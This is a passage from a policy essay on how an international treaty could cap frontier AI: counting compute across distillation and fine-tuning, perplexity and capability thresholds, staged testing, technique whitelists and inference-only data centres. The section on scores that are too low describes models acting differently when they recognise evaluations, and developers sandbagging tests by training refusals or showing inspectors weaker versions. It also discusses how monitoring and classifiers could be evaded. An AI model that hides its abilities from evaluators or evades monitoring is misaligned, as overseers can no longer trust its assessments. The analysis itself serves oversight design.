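Under Casper and colleagues' principles, a developer that trained the teacher itself would count about 10^25 FLOP. A developer that downloaded the same teacher from another company would count 4.3 × 10^22, because both the teacher and the starting model would be free open resources. Two students with identical parameters could have totals that differ more than 200-fold. This difference is reasonable in a law meant to measure how much a developer has invested, but a treaty meant to limit which models exist would have less reason to treat the two students differently.

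### Objections to counting full ancestry

Full-ancestry counting would cover a very large number of models. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than a million models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, at the end of 2024, and more than 80,000 were modified versions of Meta's Llama. If a treaty banned any model with more than 10^24 FLOP in its ancestry, every modification of an open model trained with more than that would be illegal, even a few minutes of fine-tuning to improve its Welsh. Some supporters of a ban might accept this, but the treaty could then simply ban all modification of large models, without counting computation.

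Counting a model's full ancestry also overstates what a small student gets from its teacher, because it adds the teacher's entire 10^25 FLOP to the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos's tenfold adjustment treats 10^22 FLOP of distillation as equivalent to about 10^23 FLOP of ordinary training. The tenfold figure is rough, since the results they cite range from 60 per cent less computation to 50 times less, but even a fiftyfold adjustment would make the student's run equivalent to only 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

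A developer may also not know a model's ancestry, or may lie about it. Text on the web already includes the outputs of many models, and companies that sell access to closed models often don't disclose how much computation they used. Casper and colleagues propose requiring an itemised report that auditors can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. A treaty could add a presumption, like the Commission's fallback, that an ancestor of unknown size is a large one. Neither measure helps much against a developer who claims that people wrote its training data, because the developer has to admit that there was a teacher model before anyone can presume how large it was.

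Estimation error is a smaller problem than the 1,100-fold difference between the counting rules above, which no safety margin could absorb. The Commission accepts figures that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a developer who honestly reported 8 × 10^23 might have used 1.04 × 10^24. A treaty could allow for this by requiring planned runs to stay at least 30 per cent below the limit.

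Critics also object that if thousands of developers use the same teacher, its training will be counted in thousands of totals. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because each student can learn from the whole teacher without leaving less for the others. Dividing the teacher's computation among its students would be worse, because the more students a teacher had, the less it would add to each one's total. With 1,000 students, a teacher trained with 10^25 FLOP would add only 10^22 FLOP to each.

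However, the treaty would need to specify that each run counts only once in a model's total, however many routes lead back to it. Suppose the open model in the example had also learned from the 10^25 FLOP teacher. The student would then descend from the teacher both directly and through the open model, and a careless sum would count the teacher twice, giving 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Counting only what a developer adds

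A treaty could avoid most of these difficulties by counting only the computation that a developer adds to an existing model. The one-third test and the MIRI draft's post-training cap both do this. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have used a fixed amount. A developer who fine-tuned a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have created a new regulated model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

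The limit could be a fixed amount of computation or a share of what was used to train the original model. The European Commission chose a share because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat models of different sizes unequally. In a ban, though, a share gives the largest allowance to the largest models. Under the one-third test, a developer could add up to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to a 10^25 FLOP model, which is more than three times what the MIRI draft allows for a whole new model. The 15 per cent rule would allow 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A fixed cap avoids this problem and restricts modifications to larger models more tightly, which is an advantage if the aim is to limit the most capable models.

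Any rule of this kind also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose one company adds 30 per cent to a model's training computation, and a second adds 30 per cent to the new total. Neither exceeds the one-third threshold. After nine companies have done this, the total is about 10.6 times the original (1.3^9). The Commission's guidelines have no rule for adding up changes by unrelated companies, although they allow case-by-case assessment. Pistillo and Villalobos would apply their 15 per cent limit to total fine-tuning, whether in one run or several.

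### A running total for each line of descent

Casper and colleagues mention the option of regulating "model families" instead of individual models, but they don't work out how. In the simplest version, all the models descended from one original would share a single compute budget. This would work for a family that one company controls, but not for a popular open model. If 80,000 derivatives shared a budget of 10^23 FLOP equally, each would get 1.25 × 10^18, enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 26 million tokens. If the budget weren't divided, a single developer could use it all and make everyone else's next run illegal.

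It would be better to keep a running total for each model that includes the computation used to train its predecessors. When a developer trains a model further, the new version's total is the old total plus the computation in the new run. Two developers who separately fine-tune the same original don't affect each other's totals, but if someone merges their models, the merged model's total includes both runs. The owner in the previous section who strings together seven-day runs would reach a 10^23 FLOP limit during the eleventh run, regardless of any pauses or changes of owner between runs.

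The total could start from zero for models that existed when the treaty took effect. Small modifications of large open models would then remain lawful, and nobody would have to reconstruct how a company trained a model years earlier. If the teacher and the open model in the example both predated the treaty, the student's total would be 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Distillation raises a different problem under a ban than under domestic law. A company in the EU may be able to train a large teacher and keep it off the market. Under a treaty with a 10^24 FLOP ceiling, training a new teacher of that size would be a violation, so the loophole mainly concerns teachers that already exist. If the treaty counts their training, hardly anyone can lawfully distill them, but if it doesn't, developers can keep copying their abilities into smaller models, to whatever extent distillation allows. A compromise would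 be to multiply the compute used to train on an older teacher's outputs by a fixed factor, as in Pistillo and Villalobos's tenfold adjustment. The student's run would then count as 10^23 FLOP, which would use up the MIRI draft's whole post-training allowance.

The computation used to train teachers after the treaty began should count in full toward the student's total. Otherwise a developer could lawfully train ten specialised models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and distill them all into one student. More than 9 × 10^24 FLOP of new training would have gone into that student, even if its own run was small.

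A running total depends on records that follow a model from one owner to the next, but a downloaded file of parameters doesn't come with a reliable history. Developers would have to register each new version before passing it on, and the treaty would have to treat any unregistered version as over the limit. This is practical for a few hundred large models. For the million on Hugging Face, the treaty would have to exempt the smallest runs from recording, which would again let someone build up a larger total from many small runs.

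Epoch AI's main objection to counting total computation would remain even if records were perfect, because different kinds of computation, such as reasoning training and pre-training, don't add the same amount of capability. How much reasoning training adds may also depend on the quality of the pre-trained model and the reward model, and researchers don't understand these interactions well. Developers also now generate more than ordinary training text. For Kimi K2, they used other models to produce whole practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Two models with the same audited total could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and a ban that relied on the total alone would treat them alike.

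## Prohibiting capabilities, however they were obtained

A treaty could instead list the abilities it forbids. A developer who produced a system with one of those abilities would violate it whether the ability came from pre-training, fine-tuning, distillation, extra inference or a scaffold. In the second half of 2026, politicians, researchers and the heads of two leading AI companies all called for limits tied to capability. Few of them wanted an outright ban, and none offered treaty text.

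### The calls of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill they announced in the US Congress on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks. The ban would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

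The sponsors' announcement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes an AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains", and it does not mention easy modification. A system that matched but did not surpass people at many kinds of work might be illegal under the first wording but not the second. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

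Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argue in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They want limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first demonstration would concern whether people can still monitor what the models do. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay relies on agreement between companies and doesn't explain where the first limit would fall, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence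 Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his own proposals the same day and wants legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), one of his five principles would let the authorities block training or deployment when a model's abilities pass certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

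Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, had already proposed thresholds for one ability, automating AI research. Their report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would have experts specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move chips and staff into safety research, defences against misuse, or wider use of existing AI. These measures are much milder than a ban, and the report does not argue that present levels of automation justify even them. But it makes a good case for agreeing thresholds early. People disagree about pacing AI partly because they disagree about how far automation can go, and someone who doubts that any model will reach a threshold gives up little by accepting it. The report also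 recommends that the United States and China use their official dialogue to develop risk guidelines together.

In response, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and public benefit. None of them caps capability. The first requires that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, which is close to OpenAI's criterion of monitorability. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In September he told the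 UN General Assembly that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### OpenAI's proposed measure

Altman and Brockman would measure the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training:

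Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum, over N tokens, of log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A lower number means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.7 (e^0.99) equally likely tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What Pachocki reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
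| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, capable of fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, able to use written reasoning productively |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and stay within it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning. Perplexity has a clear advantage over computation as the measure for a limit, because it improves when a developer finds a better pre-training algorithm as well as when it buys more chips. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrict gains from better algorithms, which a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would not. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce large numbers of these algorithms as soon as 2027.

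A perplexity limit would do little about the other routes to capability. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning raises a model's abilities drastically without lowering its perplexity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He infers that most of OpenAI's progress over that period came from post-training and reasoning. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 could have allowed all of that progress.

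Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, but the second divides it into 10 per cent fewer tokens. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.76, the second will have 0.84, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. Measuring per character would fix this, but the test texts would still differ, and outsiders can't see the internal code that OpenAI used as its test text.

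Perplexity is therefore a better proxy than computation for some purposes, but a treaty that is meant to apply however a capability was obtained has to test what the finished system can do.

### How a capability line would work

Negotiators would first have to choose which abilities to prohibit. Automated AI research is an obvious candidate because a model that has it can help build more capable successors. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), several large developers already cover it in their safety policies, and British and American government bodies evaluate related abilities. Google DeepMind defines two "critical capability levels" for it, and FutureSearch (2026) reports that the company listed its Gemini 4 Argon model as having reached neither. The company both set the levels and judged whether its own model had reached them.

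The treaty then needs a test for the chosen ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technical body writes 200 secret research tasks, each about a week's work for a skilled person, and the treaty forbids any system that can complete more than 20 per cent of them. Testers would have to try hard to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, by fine-tuning it on similar work, supplying good tools and allowing many attempts. Otherwise, a model that has the ability could score badly just because nobody gave it a code editor.

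The treaty would also need a margin of safety, such as a rule that developers stop at 10 per cent. On a test of 200 tasks, a score of 10 per cent could be off by about four percentage points in either direction through chance alone. That leaves roughly six points for ability that testers failed to draw out, which may be too few. Given Heim and Koessler's upper figure for later improvements, a cautious technical body might pass a model only if it expected one trained with 20 times the computation to stay below the line too.

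Finally, a pass would apply only to the version tested. Anyone who fine-tuned that version, merged it with another model or distilled it into a student model would have to test the result, and a much better scaffold would require retesting the original.

No adequate test for automated AI research exists yet. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that existing benchmarks and other evidence are insufficient to measure or forecast it. Companies use "if-then commitments", which are promises to take specific precautions if a model reaches a given ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes these as often relatively vague first attempts that companies improve as they learn. A company can revise its own commitments whenever it likes, but every change to a treaty's test could make a rival's model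 illegal. Governments would therefore have to give the technical body power to change the test and trust its decisions.

### Testing before training is complete

The most familiar objection is that nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it. Supporters can reply that a developer can save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters partway through training, and testers can examine one each time the computation doubles. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, they might test at 1.25 × 10^23, 2.5 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^23, and at the end. If a checkpoint reaches the 10 per cent margin, the developer stops the run.

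Testing takes little computation. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one round of 1,000 attempts at each of 200 tasks, with 100,000 tokens an attempt, takes 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Four rounds take less than 2 per cent of the computation for the training run. They would take a good deal of staff time, though, because a half-trained model follows instructions poorly and testers would have to fine-tune each checkpoint to learn much from it.

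Half the computation in this schedule comes after the third test, so an ability could still appear between that test and the last. Pachocki describes something like this at OpenAI, where groundbreaking mathematical results began once the company upgraded to its 0.76 model. More frequent tests near the margin would help. If a checkpoint still crossed the prohibited line, the developer would already possess what the treaty forbids and would have to be required to delete it under supervision. The agency in Sanders and Casar's bill would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

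Staged tests can't find an ability that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects new abilities in the 0.68 to 0.70 range but doesn't know what they will be, and writes that OpenAI "may not be testing for them today". A crude limit on computation or perplexity works better for such abilities, because it stops a run even if nobody has identified the danger.

### Scores that are too low

Tests can also miss an ability that is on the list. If a model fails 30 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 10 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail all 30 about 4 per cent of the time. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent with similar confidence, testers need about 300 consecutive failures. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Pachocki expects them to become more aware of evaluations. More attempts won't correct for that, so testers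 would need tasks that a model can't easily distinguish from ordinary work.

Critics also point out that models soon saturate tests, scoring so high that the results no longer distinguish between them. This matters less for a prohibition than for a ranking. If the tasks represent the forbidden ability, a model that completes nearly all of them is far over the line, and its exact score doesn't matter. Saturation is a problem when the tasks are easier than the dangerous activities they stand for. The ban would then cover harmless models unless the technical body wrote harder tasks.

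Developers pose a more difficult problem because, although they normally want high scores, a ban would make a company with a promising model want a low one. The company could train the model to refuse research tasks, show inspectors a weaker version, or postpone the most useful fine-tuning until after the test. Amodei's proposals would partly address this. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, and evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies, where they could see which version the researchers use. Testers who have the model's parameters can also try to train it to stop refusing.

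Testers can check their results against the model's training computation and perplexity. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^22, they have good reason to suspect that something is wrong and to try harder. All of this requires access to the model, which a government might refuse for a military laboratory.

### How much inference to allow in the test

A system's score depends on its scaffold and on how much inference the testers use. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of completing each of the 200 tasks in a single attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that a program can recognise a correct result. With ten attempts per task, the expected score is 9.6 per cent, just inside the margin. With 100 attempts, it is 63 per cent. The rise would usually be slower in practice, because real tasks vary in difficulty and many have no reliable checker. Even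 so, a treaty threshold of 20 per cent would have no definite meaning without a stated inference budget.

The simplest reply is to specify a compute budget in the test, based on how much computing someone could do without inspectors noticing. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could perform about 1.4 × 10^21 operations in a day at the half-speed assumed earlier. That is enough for a 100-billion-parameter model to make about 68,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each at one problem, if it generated text that efficiently. Testers can't make that many attempts at all 200 tasks, but they could plot the score at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, extrapolate from there, and fail a model whose score was still climbing steeply near the margin.

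A budget can't account for scaffolds that don't exist yet. If someone publishes a better scaffold, a model that passed in January may exceed the limit in June, even though nobody has changed its parameters. The treaty would need to treat this as a reason to withdraw permission and give owners time to comply, because it would be unfair to punish them for someone else's software.

### Using computation to decide who takes the test

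No institution could run all this on the million or more models on Hugging Face. A hybrid rule would use computation to decide which models must be tested, much as Heim and Koessler advised for domestic law, and the test results to decide which are forbidden. The trigger for testing can be much lower than a ceiling on computation, because setting it too low leads to unnecessary tests rather than bans on useful models. A trigger of 10^22 FLOP, applied to the running total along each model's line of descent, would also catch a developer who splits one large modification into several small ones.

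A single trigger would still miss changes that take little compute in models already close to the line. The treaty could therefore require earlier retesting for models that scored higher on their last test. A model that completed 1 per cent of the tasks might be allowed another 10^22 FLOP of training before its next test, while one that completed 8 per cent might need a new test after 10^20 FLOP. As a precaution, the treaty could also keep a compute ceiling above the trigger, because no list of abilities is complete. Miotti's draft similarly combines compute limits with a capability clause.

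### A sanctioned model that fails after fine-tuning

Suppose a company in one country, the original developer, trains a 30-billion-parameter model. It scores 6 per cent with full elicitation, so it becomes a sanctioned model, which the treaty allows people to use. The company publishes the model's parameters. A small firm in another country then fine-tunes it on 5 billion tokens of research records. This takes 9 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 16 hours on 16 H100s, which is less than a tenth of the 10^22 trigger. When someone later tests the new version, it scores 27 per cent.

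The small firm has developed a forbidden system, so it has broken any rule that prohibits the result alone. But if retesting was required only at 10^22 FLOP, the firm had no duty to test and may have had no way to know. Punishing it as severely as a deliberate offender would be harsh, and would discourage other firms from testing voluntarily. A better rule would protect a firm that promptly reports a failed test, stops using the model and deletes it. If the duty to retest depended on the earlier score, the firm might well have had to test, and not testing would be a violation whatever the result.

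Whether the original developer broke the rule depends on the wording. It did nothing wrong if the rule covers only systems that exhibit the ability, because its model scored 6 per cent. But the model may have been illegal from the start under Sanders and Casar's phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", since 16 hours on half a million dollars' worth of chips sounds easy. The phrase closes an important gap, but it makes a developer liable for any modification that someone later discovers. The treaty could make it more precise by giving testers a fixed fine-tuning budget, equal to the most fine-tuning anyone may do without reporting it. The model would pass only if testers couldn't raise it above the prohibited threshold within that budget. Testers might still fail where the small firm succeeded, because the firm had better data. In that case the developer should be able to rely on its pass,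 and the technical body should correct the test.

Because treaties bind governments, the small firm's government would be in breach if it had failed to enact the retesting rule or had ignored the result of a retest. The original developer's government would be in breach if it had certified the model carelessly or concealed evidence. If both governments had done what the treaty required, a forbidden system could exist without either having violated it.

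The technical body would still have to withdraw the original model's permission, but thousands of people might already have copies that they could turn into the forbidden version in a day. A company that kept its model on its own servers could restrict fine-tuning or shut the model down. A treaty could therefore reasonably demand a larger margin of safety before anyone publishes a model's parameters.

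## Limiting methods and chip uses instead of run sizes

A capability test requires at least a partly trained model. A treaty could act earlier by restricting which techniques developers use and how large groups of chips may be used. A developer would then break the rules by using a forbidden technique, or by training on chips reserved for running existing models, however small the run. The MIRI draft combines such rules with its compute limits because Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make compute limits alone less effective over time.

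### Approved techniques and restricted research

Under Article IV, a training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. Inspectors check the training code against the list before approving the run. The technical body also approves in advance some small changes the developer may make during the run. The draft's definition of methods used to create frontier models covers almost every choice a developer makes, including the architecture, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the preparation of data and how the chips share the work.

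The whitelist stops developers from using a new discovery at scale. It also helps inspectors find illegal research, because an unfamiliar technique in the code suggests that such research has taken place. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that someone who invents a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster will want to exploit it on a large cluster, which is the kind that inspectors monitor.

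Scher cites earlier work by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP, to devise about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The whitelist begins to apply at ten times that much computation, so developers could continue much of this work unseen in smaller runs.

Article VIII therefore restricts the research itself. It covers training methods that would "significantly" raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI, "dramatically" cut the computation needed to develop it, or help people escape monitoring. It also covers improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would classify this research as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, and the division could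 review it. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a specific application such as medical diagnosis would be exempt, provided it didn't advance general cognitive capabilities.

A researcher working below 10^22 FLOP may therefore try any technique that the division hasn't prohibited, but a developer above that level may use only techniques that the technical body has approved.

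Nobody has yet worked out where the boundary of restricted research should fall. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a research ban but deliberately leaves that question open, although the answer affects how well the mechanisms would work. Inspectors could enforce a ban on all new training by telling training apart from inference, but Scher thinks most realistic definitions would be harder to enforce by monitoring chip activity.

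### A data centre that may only run models

The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing AI services on monitored chips, which preserves much of the hardware's economic value. A state would have to show that a data centre was running existing services and not training anything new.

The operator would declare what its chips were doing and for how long. Inspectors would then repeat a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trusted and compare the results. If the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a prohibited run, the site would pass. Under Article VII, the operator must switch the chips off if the technical body decides that no available method gives enough assurance.

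In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider also limiting the connections between chips especially promising. Chips that run a model only need to pass text in and out, whereas chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its parameters. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else.

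For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of corrections takes up 200 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. A connection that carries one megabyte a second could send 100,000 tokens of text a second using less than half its capacity, at about four bytes a token. But it would need more than two days to send one set of corrections, and a training run requires many thousands of sets.

Even with the slow connection, a group of chips can still train a model by itself. At the speed assumed earlier for 16 H100s, a group of 128 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's post-training cap in about nine days and the Strict Threshold in three months. Scher and Thiergart were mainly concerned with large pre-training runs. To enforce limits as low as MIRI's, inspectors would need much smaller groups or would have to rely on rerunning the declared jobs.

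### Training work that consists of inference

Even perfect enforcement would leave a problem, because much of the computation used to improve a model is inference. By the formulas given earlier, generating synthetic data takes more computation than training on it whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student. In reinforcement learning, where the same model generates the text and is trained on it, generation takes more computation than training whenever the developer trains on less than a third of the text. In the earlier example, where the developer kept the best tenth, generation accounted for 77 per cent of the computation.

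An inference-only data centre could thus do three-quarters of the work in a reinforcement learning run without breaking its rule. The selected attempts in that example are about 400 gigabytes of text, which a courier could carry to another site on one small drive. Slow connections would hinder this somewhat, because reinforcement learning usually works best when the attempts come from a recent version of the model, and each new version would mean sending another 200 gigabytes back. But a developer could work in a few large rounds and accept some loss of efficiency.

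A treaty could count generating text as training if someone later trains a model on it. But the operator of a data centre often can't know what its customers will do with the text they generate, so inspectors would do better to check the training data. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-written data a run may use, which models may write it, or which subjects it may cover. Inspectors already see the data for any declared run above 10^22 FLOP, but not for smaller runs.

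AI research is harder to control by limiting how chips are used. A model that reads papers, thinks of a better algorithm and writes the code to test it is doing inference throughout, and its output may be a short description of an idea. If this work fell into the prohibited class, it would be illegal under Article VIII whether a person or a model did it, but proof that a data centre only ran existing models wouldn't show whether the work had taken place.

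The MIRI draft accepts this weakness because the models of 2025 seemed to pose little risk of it. By June 2026, Scher expected that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. If that forecast is right, the permission to run existing models would have to be much narrower than in the MIRI draft.

### When inference itself needs monitoring

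Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments can leave inference alone only while no catastrophically dangerous model exists. His definition includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop such a model, or be modified to do either. A model that could automate AI research would qualify even if it were otherwise harmless. Once such a model existed, governments would have to detect forbidden uses or ensure that chips ran only approved models.

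Automated classifiers would screen prompts, outputs and the model's tool calls for forbidden uses. AI companies already do this to catch some kinds of misuse, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the classifiers had screened everything. Users could also disguise their work, for example by splitting a research project into ordinary programming questions. And someone would still have to define which research is forbidden.

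A list of approved models would spare inspectors from reading anyone's conversations. Chips would have to prove which model they were running, and the technical body would approve only models it believed incapable of restricted research. Scher prefers this to a list of banned models because testers can't reliably rule out an ability. But hospitals and schools, as well as AI researchers, would be unable to use a capable model. As with a capability test, the technical body would also have to make a new decision for every fine-tuned version or much better scaffold. The nearest precedent is the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

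Both methods work only on chips that inspectors monitor. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He estimates that the parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Governments would therefore have to find and monitor much smaller clusters. They couldn't rely on ordering the developer to delete the model, because nobody knows how to prove that no copy survives. Barnett concludes that never training such a model would cost far less.

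The one partial exception is a model that would be dangerous only when it used an enormous amount of inference. People might be able to use it that way only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

According to Barnett, governments keep the option of restraining AI only if they can find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and trust their monitoring to withstand tampering by a hostile state. Training a dangerous model must still require a large, monitored cluster, and any model trained below the compute threshold must be safe. The conditions also fail if anyone has already developed or released a dangerous model. The major powers must accept inspections and be willing to punish violations.

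Some of these conditions would be easier to restore than others. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, but Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model. He recommends that governments start tracking chips now, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, fund better monitoring, and require companies to report new capabilities. He also recommends that the United States and China exchange information. He wants governments to act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

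That kind of uncertainty could justify acting early at almost any time, so the case for acting early depends on how burdensome the measures are. Reporting and chip tracking are light burdens compared with a ban. Barnett's suggestion that small buyers rent chips remotely instead of owning them would be more burdensome, because it would leave universities and small firms dependent on a few large companies.

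### Three borderline cases

| Work | Whitelist for runs above 10^22 FLOP | Article VIII of the MIRI draft | "Inference only" data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical model trained with a more efficient optimiser | Forbidden until the technical body approves the optimiser | Free, unless the optimiser also improves general-purpose AI | Forbidden |
| A new fine-tuning method | Forbidden until approved | Restricted if the gain is "significant" or "dramatic" | Forbidden |
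| A better scaffold | Not covered | Unclear | Allowed |

Suppose a hospital group finds an optimiser that trains its scan-reading model with a tenth of the usual computation. If the optimiser works only because of some peculiarity of medical scans, the exemption for applications should protect it. If it also works on language models, it could cut the computation needed to train general-purpose AI by the same factor, even though the hospital group's own model has a narrow purpose.

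The obvious way to find out whether the optimiser is general is to train a small language model with it, but that experiment might itself be restricted research. The technical body should therefore run the test privately. If the optimiser proved general, the division could classify the work as controlled and review any paper before publication, so that the hospital could keep using its model. Article IV also lets the technical body authorise medical training runs, even above 10^24 FLOP.

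The draft's definition of a training method plainly covers fine-tuning methods, so the dispute would be about the size of the efficiency gain. If a company discovered a fine-tuning method that made training 12 per cent more efficient, any reviewer would probably call the gain modest.

Ten methods that each made training 12 per cent more efficient would together make it about three times as efficient (1.12^10), which is a year of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. A division that judged each paper separately could approve all ten. It would do better to classify small general improvements as controlled and keep a running total of their effects.

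Scaffolds are the hardest case. Article II leaves them out, and the list in Article VIII names only improvements in training and chips. But the word "includes" before that list suggests it is not exhaustive, and the article's general aim is to restrict research that would materially advance towards superintelligence. The division could therefore add scaffolds to the list, but it would have to distinguish dangerous ones from the retry loops and note-keeping tools that ordinary software companies routinely write.

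### The objection that such rules forbid too much

Wording broad enough to close these gaps would also cover much harmless work. *Article VIII*, If Anyone Builds It's version of the clause, restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It doesn't require the improvement to be significant, and it has no exemption for applications. A technique that let language models learn from 5 per cent less text would be restricted even if it was developed only to improve a spellchecker. The article also restricts research into any kind of AI other than machine learning. Scher acknowledges that badly implemented restrictions could damage legitimate research, and that a government could misuse the monitoring for political repression.

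Supporters can answer that the MIRI draft exempts specific applications and lets the technical body authorise particular kinds of training. These exemptions would protect a model that reads scans or steers a car. They help less with "scientific discovery", which the draft also lists as an application, because a model that could make discoveries in many sciences would be very general, and AI research is one of those sciences. Such cases would depend on the condition about general cognitive capabilities, for which the draft provides no test.

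Researchers who want to obey the law could get approval in advance, either by asking the division for a ruling or by registering their plans. Scher notes that if registration were available, anyone caught doing unregistered work could hardly claim it was an accident. Ethics boards already review medical experiments in advance, though slowly, and he thinks automation could make the process much faster.

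Reviewers would still find it hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages, and a reviewer could reasonably have approved it as a specific application. The division could reclassify a technique once its wider uses became clear, but anyone who had read a published paper about it would still know how it worked.

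Regular review could correct categories that proved too broad. The division may change them at researchers' request, and member states would hold a review conference every three years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most proposals also envisage eventually ending the restrictions, because broad limits give up some of the benefits of AI. But the United States and China could each veto a change under the MIRI draft, so either could preserve a category that hampered its rival's researchers more than its own.

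## The case for covering developers or requiring notice instead of banning runs

Compute ceilings, capability tests and lists of approved techniques all need a technical definition of what is forbidden, and some critics doubt that any such definition can last. Dean Ball, an American policy writer who now works at OpenAI, has argued this at length, though about domestic regulation rather than a treaty. Governments could partly avoid the problem by placing duties on the largest developers, whatever methods they use. They could also require developers to declare large runs in advance without limiting the runs themselves.

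### Ball's case against compute thresholds

Ball set out the argument in about October 2024 in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers each year, so regulators have to keep raising it to spare small firms. But developers also learn to use computation more efficiently, so a higher threshold soon misses models as capable as those regulators meant to cover. Ball's example is GPT-4, which by his figure had 1.8 trillion parameters when it came out in March 2023. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

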